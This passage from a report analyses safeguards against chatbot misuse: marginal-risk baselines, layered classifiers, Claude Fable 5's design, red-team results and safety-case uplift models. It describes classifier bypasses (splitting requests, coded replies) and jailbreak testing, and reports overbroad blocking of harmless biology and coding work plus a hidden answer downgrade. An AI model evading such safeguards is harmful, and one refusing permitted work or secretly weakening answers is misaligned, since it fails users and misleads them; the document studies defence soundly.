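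The strongest reason to resist the argument is that if every company accepts it, they may all fail to prevent harm they could prevent together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year want help with a crime that only two chatbots can give, and neither blocks it. If one company adds a perfect safeguard, all 1,000 go to the other chatbot. Each company can truthfully say that its own safeguard would stop nobody, but if both added one, they would stop all 1,000. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that companies could each behave recklessly partly because they expect the others to. *Marginal risk is BS*, a 2026 forum post, more bluntly compares AI companies to a virus laboratory that excuses its poor security by pointing to the other laboratories.

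Small increases in risk can also add up over successive releases. If each new model may be 10% riskier than the riskiest one available, ten releases can multiply the risk by about 2.6. European transport regulators use a similar rule, under which a new system may not be riskier than existing ones, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that mature industries measure against a stable baseline. With AI, the baseline moves every few months. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects judging each open-weight release against the last.

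These objections apply best to decisions that companies can still reverse together. Two companies with closed chatbots can both add safeguards next month, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. Open models also have benefits. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, used one of them, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026.

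### Choosing a baseline

Anyone who calculates marginal risk has to choose a baseline, and the choice can decide the answer. The uplift that a model m gives to a person u on date t can be written as

$$\text{uplift} = S_u(A_t + m) - S_u(A_t)$$

where A is the set of tools the person could use on that date, and S is their chance of succeeding with those tools. Writing it this way puts combinations into the sum, because the new model may make the existing ones more useful. To judge a leak in a model that is already public, the developer compares the person's chances with and without the leak, and leaves the model's harmless abilities in both.

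To estimate how much risk a chatbot adds, a developer first has to choose what to compare it with. Studies of dangerous capabilities usually compare a model with internet search. GovAI lists other possibilities, including human performance, the technology of an earlier year and the company's own previous model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* divides them into baselines without modern AI and baselines that include the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about specifying which they use. A developer should probably publish both, because a baseline that includes current models shows how much one company's decision matters today, while one from before modern AI shows how much danger AI has added altogether.

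In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, the weak model was small enough to run on a good home computer. Agreement among three stronger models determined the correct answers, and two of those models, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3, are also open-weight. Anyone able to run one of them could in principle get the answers by asking it directly. So on these 50 questions, GPT-5 provides a large uplift to someone with only a home computer and almost none to someone who can rent a server.

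The developer therefore also has to specify which kind of user the baseline describes. A state-backed team can run any open model and has specialists to correct the model's mistakes. A novice may know of only two or three chatbots and have never heard of open weights. If the developer averages over all users, or considers only the most resourceful attacker, a leak that mainly helps novices can look harmless.

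A baseline should also be dated, because each capable open release raises it permanently. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison on the day of release can't determine how much harm will follow, since people keep modifying the model. Jones and colleagues make a similar point about closed models, which may become more dangerous when attackers can combine them with a new model, even if their developer changes nothing.

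Developers currently choose their own baselines, so they have some freedom to pick a flattering one after seeing the results. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, every company scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify. AISI and CAISI can measure what open models do, which would give every developer the same baseline figures. Even without an outside authority, a developer could announce the tools, user and date its baseline assumes before running the tests.

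The uplift also needs to be measured in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### The same leak in January and in June

Suppose that in January someone discovers a jailbreak that makes a closed chatbot give expert help with breaking into a certain kind of office network. In June, another company releases an open-weight model that can help with this nearly as well.

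| Person and baseline | Chance without the leak, January | Chance without the leak, June | Chance with the leak | Uplift, January | Uplift, June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal, with all other tools | 15% | 38% | 40% | 25 points | 2 points |
| Criminal, with a search engine only | 10% | 10% | 40% | 30 points | 30 points |
| Novice, with a search engine and other chatbots | 1% | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 4 points |

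Compared with all the other tools available, the leak is serious for the criminal in January but trivial in June, when the criminal can run an open model instead, even though the chatbot and the jailbreak haven't changed. Compared with only a search engine, the leak looks equally serious in both months. The novice doesn't know how to run an open model, so the leak helps the novice as much in June as in January, at least until someone offers the open model through a simple website.

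If 100 such criminals try each month, the leak causes 25 extra break-ins a month until the open release. Leaving the leak open from the start of January to the end of May would cause 125 extra break-ins, and fixing it at the end of January would prevent 100 of them. In June the fix would prevent only two a month, but it would already have done most of its good.

The June rating can also hide how much worse things have become. With the leak closed, criminals succeed 15 times a month in January and 38 times a month in June. The leak looks small in June because criminals can now do most of the same damage with the open model.

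If the June release had been a rival's closed chatbot with poor safeguards, the rival could add a good classifier in July, and the criminal's chance without the leak would fall back to 15%. A developer that had left its own leak unfixed because the rival's chatbot was just as bad would again be responsible for 25 extra break-ins a month. A developer can therefore lower a leak's priority more confidently after an open release, which is permanent, than after a competitor releases a poorly safeguarded closed chatbot.

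## Choosing defences and naming the attacker each one stops

Once a developer knows who might attack its chatbot and what other tools they have, it can choose safeguards. No safeguard stops everyone, so developers combine several, an approach engineers call defence in depth. This works best when the safeguards fail against different people, because a second filter adds almost no protection if the same trick gets past both.

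### From the login page to the reply

The first defence is the provider's identity check. For most public chatbots this is an email address or nothing, which stops hardly anyone who means harm. Country restrictions do a little more, but resellers get round them. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals off Claude Fable 5, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it suspended the model for everyone. Asking every user for a passport would deter novices, who usually have most to lose from being identified, but it would also turn away people without documents and people who don't want their name attached to health questions.

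The next defence is the input classifier, which reads the request before the model answers. It can block an openly dangerous question or a request in an obvious cipher. It doesn't stop an attacker who splits a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, and it can't check the model's reply.

If the request gets through, the model itself may decline because of its refusal training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 also covers Claude Mythos 5, the same model without some of the safeguards, so its results show what refusal training does alone. Mythos 5 avoided giving harmful help on 97.09% of single harmful requests in seven languages, and it wrongly declined 0.03% of requests that were sensitive but acceptable. Refusal training therefore rarely gets in the way of honest users, and it covers subjects for which nobody has built a classifier. It stops the curious and some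 impulsive people, but hobbyists have more practice in beating it than any other layer.

The output classifier then checks the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. It can stop a recognisably dangerous answer however cleverly someone phrased the question, but it won't stop someone who asks for a harmless piece of a harmful plan. Honest users may find a reply that stops in the middle more annoying than a refusal.

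### Constitutional classifiers

The best-documented classifiers of this kind come from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained theirs mostly on artificial examples. They wrote a constitution, a plain-language list of content to block and content to allow, and had a language model generate examples of both. They then varied the examples so that the classifiers would recognise disguised versions, and used a large pool of harmless text to reduce false positives. To change what is blocked, the developer can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

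Red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version without finding a universal jailbreak, but that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and needed about 23% more computing. In a public demonstration in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak for the later design.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses found in further testing. An attacker could get past the input classifier by scattering a harmful request through harmless material and having the model reassemble it. They could get past the output classifier by having the model answer in coded language that only made sense alongside the question. Both attacks worked because each classifier checked only half of the conversation. The attacks also made the model's answers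 less accurate. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally and 32.3% or 49% under two such attacks.

The researchers replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the request and reply together. It was harder to fool but took 50% more computation, so they put a classifier that needs less computation in front of it to pick out suspicious conversations. In the final version, this first stage is a probe, a small formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. On one open-weight model, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system combines the scores from both stages.

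| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Red-team attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost, previous generation = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous generation, separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for request and reply | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier first | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe first | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

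The lower computing cost is the most solid result, and it matters a great deal for a service with a billion users. The probe also makes different mistakes from the separate classifier, so checking with both is worthwhile.

The gain in robustness is less certain. In about 1,736 hours of work on the final system, red-teamers found one high-risk jailbreak, meaning one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. At the old system's rate, the same number of attempts would have found 3.7 on average, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The paper also reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that gets answers to all eight questions. Sharma and colleagues had counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on a majority of questions, and the one found here meets that definition.

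The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older system refused only 0.073%, so the improvement may be smaller than the headline figures suggest. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. These classifiers therefore seem well suited to stopping novices and most hobbyists, and to making experts work for days.

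### Watching accounts and reviewing old traffic

The remaining layers act after one or many messages. Conversation monitoring looks for a harmful pattern that no single message shows. The model can do some of this itself. Anthropic's reviewers saw Mythos 5 decline later requests in a conversation because of what the user had already assembled through earlier ones, even when the user proposed starting afresh. Account monitoring looks for such patterns across conversations. As described earlier, it misses people who keep changing accounts and wrongly flags people whose work involves alarming subjects. It also reduces honest users' privacy.

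Review of stored traffic can be slower and more thorough, because nobody is waiting for a reply. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including business traffic, to find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to reduce false positives. Because review happens after the chatbot has answered, it is useful against a group that needs the chatbot's help for months, but nearly useless against someone who asks one question on the morning of an attack. It is also weaker against a team that spaces its questions over a year, because only a fragment of the team's work is in storage at any time, unless something it did led Anthropic to keep the record longer.

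Bans deter people only to the extent that new accounts are hard to get, so they mostly stop the curious and some novices. A wrongful ban harms an honest user far more than a wrongful refusal does.

Rapid retraining fixes a vulnerability for all users at once. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new classifier against a technique that Amazon researchers had reported, and says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Retraining of this kind mostly stops novices and casual users who copy published tricks, not attackers who keep their methods private. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If every fix adds false positives and nobody later corrects them, the service gets steadily worse for programmers.

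### The design of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, uses all of these layers. Hacking requests are hard to handle because defenders and attackers ask for much the same things. Anthropic sorts them into four categories, according to whether attackers or defenders gain more from the answer.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
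| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding malware from security software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in), writing attack code, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share |
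| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing updates, analysing existing malware | Allow; any block is probably an error |

Much of the third category falls in the safety margin. A classifier produces something like a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more requests that are probably fine. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also helps against jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the boundary may get only a harmless answer from inside the margin.

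The line between the second and third categories depends on what rival models can do, so it shifts with the moving baseline described earlier.

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable on Claude's website or apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Developers who reach Fable through the API get a refusal with a stated reason unless they choose the automatic fallback. The fallback gives honest users a slightly worse answer, which is much better than none, and gives attackers only what they could have got from Opus 4.8 anyway. That would still be quite a lot without Opus 4.8's own safeguards. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash*, Opus 4.8 could reproduce nearly 80% of known software flaws from a general description with its safeguards off, but only 1% with them on.

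Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions. This can't be compared directly with the classifier research, which measured the share of messages. If a session has 20 messages (an invented figure), a filter that blocks 0.05% of messages at random would affect about 1% of sessions, so Fable's filters may have affected up to five times as many. The burden also fell on particular users, such as security researchers, who complained in SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* that Fable rejected innocuous tasks, such as reading a blog post. One said that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards, although secure coding is on Anthropic's own list of things to allow.

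Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the block sometimes comically broad. Over the next weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut biology-related fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead, by about 85% in its tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and designing molecules still go to the weaker model.

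In September, Anthropic said that users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cyber safeguards with Fable 5.1 (*Made with Fable 5.1*). Part of that reduction came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, though not to write attacks that use them, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became.

Launching with wide filters and then narrowing them seems reasonable, since a developer can correct a false positive later but can't withdraw a dangerous answer. But this meant honest specialists bore most of the burden during the first months, while Anthropic was earning money from the model's other uses.

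### What outside testers got through

Anthropic had outsiders attack the cyber safeguards before and around the launch. Some of them tested Claude Opus 4.8 with nearly the same safeguards.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions within hours; later, some multi-step hacking, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
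| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on one simpler task each |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier attack; about five more on automated search | Attacked a flaw in the Firefox browser; solved several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
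| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | Failed to produce ransomware |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests; completed no tasks |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No help with single harmful requests |

The first and last rows show different results because the testers used different attacks. The partner used jailbreaks that were already public and got nothing from single questions, while AISI's experts developed their own and got answers within hours. Adaptive attackers do better than fixed ones. SC Media described the Firefox attack as one on an earlier version of the safeguards, but according to the system card, Trajectory Labs then spent five days adapting it to the launch configuration. The newer safeguards therefore delayed the attack but did not prevent it.

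The bounty results are also weaker evidence than their size suggests. Participants couldn't automate their attempts through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, and a real attacker could do both. Anthropic's automated attacker, which could rewind, completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards. Anthropic considers the 5% unimportant because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

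The company says it expects the classifiers to hold for several days against top experts. Stating the goal this way is useful because it implies who the classifiers are meant to stop. Few novices can keep up an expert attack for a week, but state-backed teams and some criminal gangs could pay people to do so.

### Verified access

Safeguards that stop novices also hinder professionals, so developers have begun to offer the blocked abilities to people who prove who they are. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group that defends important software. Its Cyber Verification Program now offers some weaker models with fewer cyber restrictions and is due to include Mythos models. A Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, relaxes only the biology restrictions for vetted scientists. This limit is sensible because a virologist has little need for attack code.

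OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber, its scheme for defensive hackers, in February 2026, with lighter checks for more people. Individuals could verify their identity online, companies could ask for access for a whole team, and researchers who needed more permissive models could apply to a smaller invitation-only programme. OpenAI had already required some organisations to show government identification before using its most advanced models through the API. The two companies' schemes now look fairly alike in structure, with more vetting for more dangerous abilities. Anthropic's strongest model was still open only to a set of US organisations in September.

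Verification establishes who someone is and perhaps where they work, but not what they intend. The researchers in Anthropic's biology cases worked on real scientific projects, and some people like them could probably pass a credential check. Criminals can also steal verified accounts, as they already steal API keys. Verification helps most against novices, who have no credentials, and against anyone who fears being identified. It also gives the provider someone to hold responsible.

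Privacy is the first of three main objections to these arrangements. The 30-day retention rule overrode contracts in which Anthropic had promised businesses that it would keep none of their data, and the research firm Forrester pointed out in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that customers could not opt out. Forrester also noted that the retention period matched the 30 days in a White House order on sharing models with the government. Anthropic told CyberScoop that the two were unrelated. It says that it doesn't train models on the data, logs all employee access to it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

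Anthropic has since changed the rule for large customers. Under its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system, the traffic stays in storage that the customer controls, Anthropic's automated checks still run, and the customer's own staff do any human review by default. This should still catch a rogue employee, but it is a weaker defence if the customer itself is the attacker, because its own staff would be reviewing the evidence against it. The system was due to arrive in stages from the autumn. Until then, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no retention, which left Anthropic unable to review their traffic later.

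Independent researchers have a different complaint: people who hunt for software flaws at home do useful work, but without an employer to vouch for them they may fail an application that a bank's security team would pass. Forrester expects the divide between defenders with access and those without to widen. Anthropic's best reply is its September decision to let every Fable user look for flaws, since this helps more people than any application process. But Anthropic has not yet made a similar concession to unaffiliated biologists, or to defenders outside the United States who need the strongest model.

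The hardest objection to answer is about power, because Anthropic decides who gets its models' best abilities while also using and selling them itself. Forrester notes that it sets the limits without any real public governance. The objection grew stronger because Fable also restricted work on building advanced AI models, which could protect Anthropic from competitors. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). He said that the company with the leading model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, and that everyone else should have access. Another critic in Fortune (2026) argued that concentrating these abilities slows scientific progress.

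Anthropic replies that faster progress at other companies could produce equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, but concedes that it is uncertain how severe this risk is. It has also called for regulation that would apply to all developers. The case for restricting attack code is stronger, because the victims are identifiable and AISI has tested the abilities independently. For restrictions on AI development, outsiders must rely on the judgement of the company, which benefits from those restrictions. An outside body that could hear appeals from rejected applicants would partly answer the objection to both kinds of restriction.

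### Training a model without the dangerous knowledge

The safeguards covered so far are all meant to stop the model from revealing something it knows. Filtering the training data, described earlier as a defence for open-weight models, could also protect a hosted chatbot, because the model would have little dangerous knowledge to reveal to an attacker who got past the other safeguards.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers used a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of small models, then tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on the dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filtering cut accuracy above chance by about a third, with little effect on the models' other abilities.

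O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered training data more thoroughly in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Others have since disputed why such models resist retraining, as described earlier. The models could also still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, which is a serious limit for any chatbot with web search.

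A capable model may also work out things it was never taught. Anthropic says it didn't train Mythos 5 specifically to predict whether an altered virus shell would assemble, yet its Mythos models beat specialised protein models at the task by general biological reasoning. Filtering training data therefore probably works better for recipes than for the ability to reason about a new problem. It is even less promising for hacking, since much of the skill is ordinary programming, which a developer can hardly leave out.

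Filtering the training data would also affect honest users for longer than a classifier does. Anthropic loosened its biology classifier in a few weeks, and it can switch the classifier off for a vetted scientist. A filtered model lacks the knowledge entirely, so the developer would have to train a second model for professionals. Filtering is more worthwhile for open-weight models, because other safeguards are so easy to remove. In a hosted chatbot, it makes sense for a narrow set of facts that almost no honest user needs, with classifiers covering the rest.

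### Whether safeguards should be secret

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the equipment. Only the key should be secret, because an army can change a key quickly. Engineers still follow this principle, partly because designs leak and open ones get more scrutiny. A chatbot developer that followed it would publish its safeguards and test them against people who know how they work.

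But a classifier has no key. If an attacker learns exactly where its boundary lies, they can write requests that fall just outside it, and changing the boundary means retraining. Banks and email providers keep their fraud and spam rules private for this reason.

Secrecy probably delays attackers only a little when a classifier acts while the user waits. Attackers learn something about the classifier's boundary from each blocked message, and the automated search by Davies and colleagues, described earlier, needed no other information. Attackers can learn the same thing from Fable's visible fallback. Secrecy helps more in account monitoring and later review, where attackers get no immediate response and may never learn which of their messages looked suspicious.

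In June 2026, Anthropic hid a safeguard in Fable, which gave users weaker help with building advanced AI models and didn't tell them. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, the company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that takes time. It said a hidden one could target fewer requests and cause very few false positives. After complaints, Anthropic called hiding it "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguard visible within days of the launch. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

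The complaints were justified even if the company was right about false positives. A researcher who gets a poor answer because of a hidden downgrade can't tell that the model could have done better, and may draw wrong conclusions or waste weeks. Hiding downgrades also prevents anyone outside the company from counting the false positives, and gives users reason to doubt every other disappointing answer, including those no safeguard affected.

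A developer can reasonably publish which subjects it blocks, what happens to a blocked request and how outside tests went, while keeping exact thresholds, training examples and monitoring signals private. Anthropic's four categories roughly follow this division. Anthropic also publishes its system prompts and doesn't treat leaking them as a security problem, so hobbyists who extract them gain nothing. In its estimates, the developer should assume that a patient attacker will learn most of the private information.

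### Which defence stops whom

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, found that companies' safety policies concentrate on low-skilled attackers. They generally set no thresholds for skilled, well-funded groups, although these could cause the greatest harm. Chatbot safeguards have the same bias. Anthropic says that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. A state that stole the weights would bypass every layer of defence except the filtering of training data, so defending against states depends mostly on computer security.

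Fraudsters are hard to stop because they ask for ordinary writing, and Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover scams that involve no malware. Account monitoring helps, as do banks and dating sites, which see the victim's side of the transaction.

The table gives rough judgements of how many people in each class a defence would stop or seriously delay. It covers requests for dangerous help, so it leaves out hidden instructions, planted text and users in distress.

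| Defence | The curious | Jailbreak hobbyists | Novices with harmful intent | Fraudsters and other criminals | Violent individuals and groups | State-backed teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary account checks | Few | Few | Few | Few | Few | Few |
| Verified access to dangerous abilities | Most | Most | Most | Some | Most | Some |
| Input and output classifiers | Most | Most | Most | Few | Some | Some |
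| Refusal training | Most | Few | Some | Few | Some | Few |
| Conversation and account monitoring | Few | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Later review of stored traffic | Few | Some | Some | Some | Some, if they plan for weeks | Some |
| Bans | Most | Few | Some | Few | Some | Few |
| Rapid retraining | Most | Some | Most | Few | Some | Few |
| Filtering training data | Most | Most | Some, fewer with web search | Few | Some | Few |

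## Arguing before release that the risk is acceptable

Every defence lets some attackers through, so before releasing a chatbot, a developer has to decide whether the remaining harm is small enough. It should also be able to explain its reasoning to someone with no stake in the launch. Engineers in other industries do this with a safety case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the British military's definition of one as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A claim that a model is safe in general doesn't meet this definition. The application and environment matter because the same model might be safe enough as a monitored chatbot but dangerous if anyone can download it.

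The developer of a weak model can argue that it couldn't help an attacker much even without safeguards. Once tests suggest that a model could, the argument has to rest on the safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* also mentions the option of making society better able to withstand misuse, for example by fixing software flaws before attackers find them.

### Turning red-team hours into attacker effort

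Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out such an argument for an imaginary developer. The main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't add more expected harm than a threshold the developer has chosen. Four other claims support it:

- The assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one known route to harm.
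- The developer's tests don't understate what those novices could get from it.
- If the risk starts to rise after release, the developer will notice and correct it within a month.
- The safeguards stay in place.

A reviewer who refutes any one of these claims has defeated the main claim, so an outsider can see where to look. The first claim is hard to defend for a public chatbot. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Boko Haram's teams, with their trainers and paid subscriptions, don't fit that description, so the developer would need a separate argument about them. The $30,000 limit is also about twice FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200 on the cost of jailbreaking the strongest models, so that result alone can't show that a novice would run out of money.

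The tests for the second claim work as follows:

1. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that covers the whole route to harm.
2. Red-teamers try to get the requests answered, in any order and with any wording.
3. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards).
4. The developer plots how many requests each red-teamer got answered against the time they spent.
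5. A second team measures how long it takes to replace a banned account, and the developer adds that time.
6. The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours tested.

A half-hearted red team makes safeguards look stronger than they are. The hypothetical developer therefore hires people with a record of getting past safeguards, pays them large sums for success and makes sure they own no shares in the company. The red team can use any resource a novice could, including forums, other chatbots and black markets.

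The imaginary developer also checks users' identities through a service such as the US government's login.gov, which makes it hard for banned users to return. Few public chatbots do this, so the fifth step would add hardly any time for them.

The hours then go into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. It estimates the yearly harm as

$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage when one succeeds, f(t) describes how long attackers persist, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who has spent time t. The developer works this out once with the safeguarded assistant and once with no assistant. The difference is the uplift.

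In this model, safeguards slow attackers down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker needs 100 answers and could get five a day from a chatbot without safeguards, finishing on day 20. If red-teaming shows that getting past the safeguards for those answers takes another 40 days, the attacker finishes on day 60. If every attacker would persist for 20 days but only one in 50 would persist for 60, the safeguards stop 98% of attackers, even though a patient one can still get every answer. The argument that the risk is acceptable can therefore succeed even when experts know how to break the safeguards.

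The model has six main assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. One is that attempts don't affect each other, which is false when one person teaches a jailbreak to many others. Another is that attackers send the safeguarded assistant the same requests they would send an unprotected one. But a sensible attacker would get the easy answers from an open-weight model and spend time evading the safeguards for only a few harder requests.

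### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and it assumes that each person gets either all of the chatbot's help or none. Suppose 1,000 people a year seriously want help with a particular kind of attack, and the help raises each person's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, an increase of 0.004. With no safeguards, all 1,000 get the help, which causes 1,000 × 0.004 = 4 extra successful attacks a year. With safeguards, only 20 people persist long enough to get it, which causes 20 × 0.004 = 0.08 extra successful attacks a year, or about one every 12 years. If the developer's threshold is 0.1 extra successful attacks a year, it can release the chatbot with safeguards.

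Then someone publishes a jailbreak that half of the 1,000 can use, and it works for one month. About 83 of them ask that month. Roughly 42 get through with the jailbreak, and one more gets through without it. About 18 get through over the other 11 months, at the same rate as before. The year's total rises from 20 people to about 61, which triples the extra successes to 0.24.

| Time the jailbreak works | Extra successes that year | Compared with no jailbreak |
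| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0.08 | – |
| Two days | 0.09 | 1.1 times |
| One month | 0.24 | 3 times |
| Three months | 0.57 | 7 times |
| All year | 2.04 | 25 times |

To stay under 0.1, the developer would have to fix the jailbreak in less than four days. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards, and their example settings gave the developer much more time. The risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a one-month response was fast enough.

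The two answers differ because they assume the help takes effect at different speeds. In the simple sum, everyone who asks during the bad month gets the full benefit at once, while in the simulation an attempt takes weeks or months, and a fix interrupts most attempts partway. The simulation is probably more accurate for growing a dangerous virus, and the simple sum for writing attack code, which a person can get in an afternoon and keep. Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving harms as an open problem. They also assume that publishing a jailbreak doesn't prompt anyone new to try, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak spreads widely.

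### Which numbers to believe

| Input | Value in the example | Where it would come from | How well known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra time needed to get past the safeguards | 40 days | Red-teaming | Best, though measured on experts |
| How long a public jailbreak works | One month | Records of earlier fixes | Fairly well, for jailbreaks the developer hears about |
| Gain in the chance of success | 0.4 points | Capability tests and trials with novices | Poorly |
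| Share of attackers who persist | 1 in 50 | Survey of specialists | A guess |
| Share who can use a public jailbreak | Half | Judgement | A guess |
| People who seriously want help | 1,000 | Judgement, past crimes | A guess |

If the number of people, the share who persist and the gain from the help could each be three times too high or too low, the errors multiply, and the 0.08 could be anything from 0.003 to 2.2. Even the trials of novices described earlier couldn't establish whether the chatbots of 2025 helped or hindered. The gain also depends on what people could do without the chatbot, so the release of a strong open-weight model can suddenly shrink it.

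Estimates of how much a risk changes are more reliable than estimates of its total size. The safeguards cut the risk fifty-fold whether 100 people want help or 10,000, and however much the help is worth to each of them, provided that those who persist gain about as much as those who give up would have. The tripling after the jailbreak doesn't depend on those two inputs either. A developer can therefore give fairly good evidence that its safeguards greatly reduce a risk, but the decision to release depends on whether the remaining risk is below a particular number, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

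The safety case by Clymer and colleagues has the same weakness. Red-team results support its estimate of evasion time, but it relies on "expert assessment" for the claims that only one route to harm matters, that the requests represent that route, and that the model's inputs are cautious. They call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and argue that an uncertain model is generally better than none. That seems right if the developer publishes the inputs, because a critic can then replace the 1,000 with 5,000 and see how the result changes, which isn't possible with a bare statement that the risk is low.

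Developers haven't always published a full argument that the risk is acceptable. The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* judged that OpenAI and Anthropic had given decent evidence for their biology safeguards, though "not a full valid safety case", and that Google DeepMind had given almost none.

### What official guidance asks for

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which actors they must stop, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan together are enough. The safeguards it describes include measures that keep the others working over time, such as retraining. The institute also wants outsiders to gather or assess the evidence, and suggests publishing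 the final justification with sensitive parts removed.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), goes into more detail on attackers. Developers following this guidance write threat profiles before they train a model. Each profile covers who the attacker is, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, where the model helps in that chain, and what the harm would be. The developers then estimate likelihood and impact, considering how many malicious people may exist and what other tools they have.

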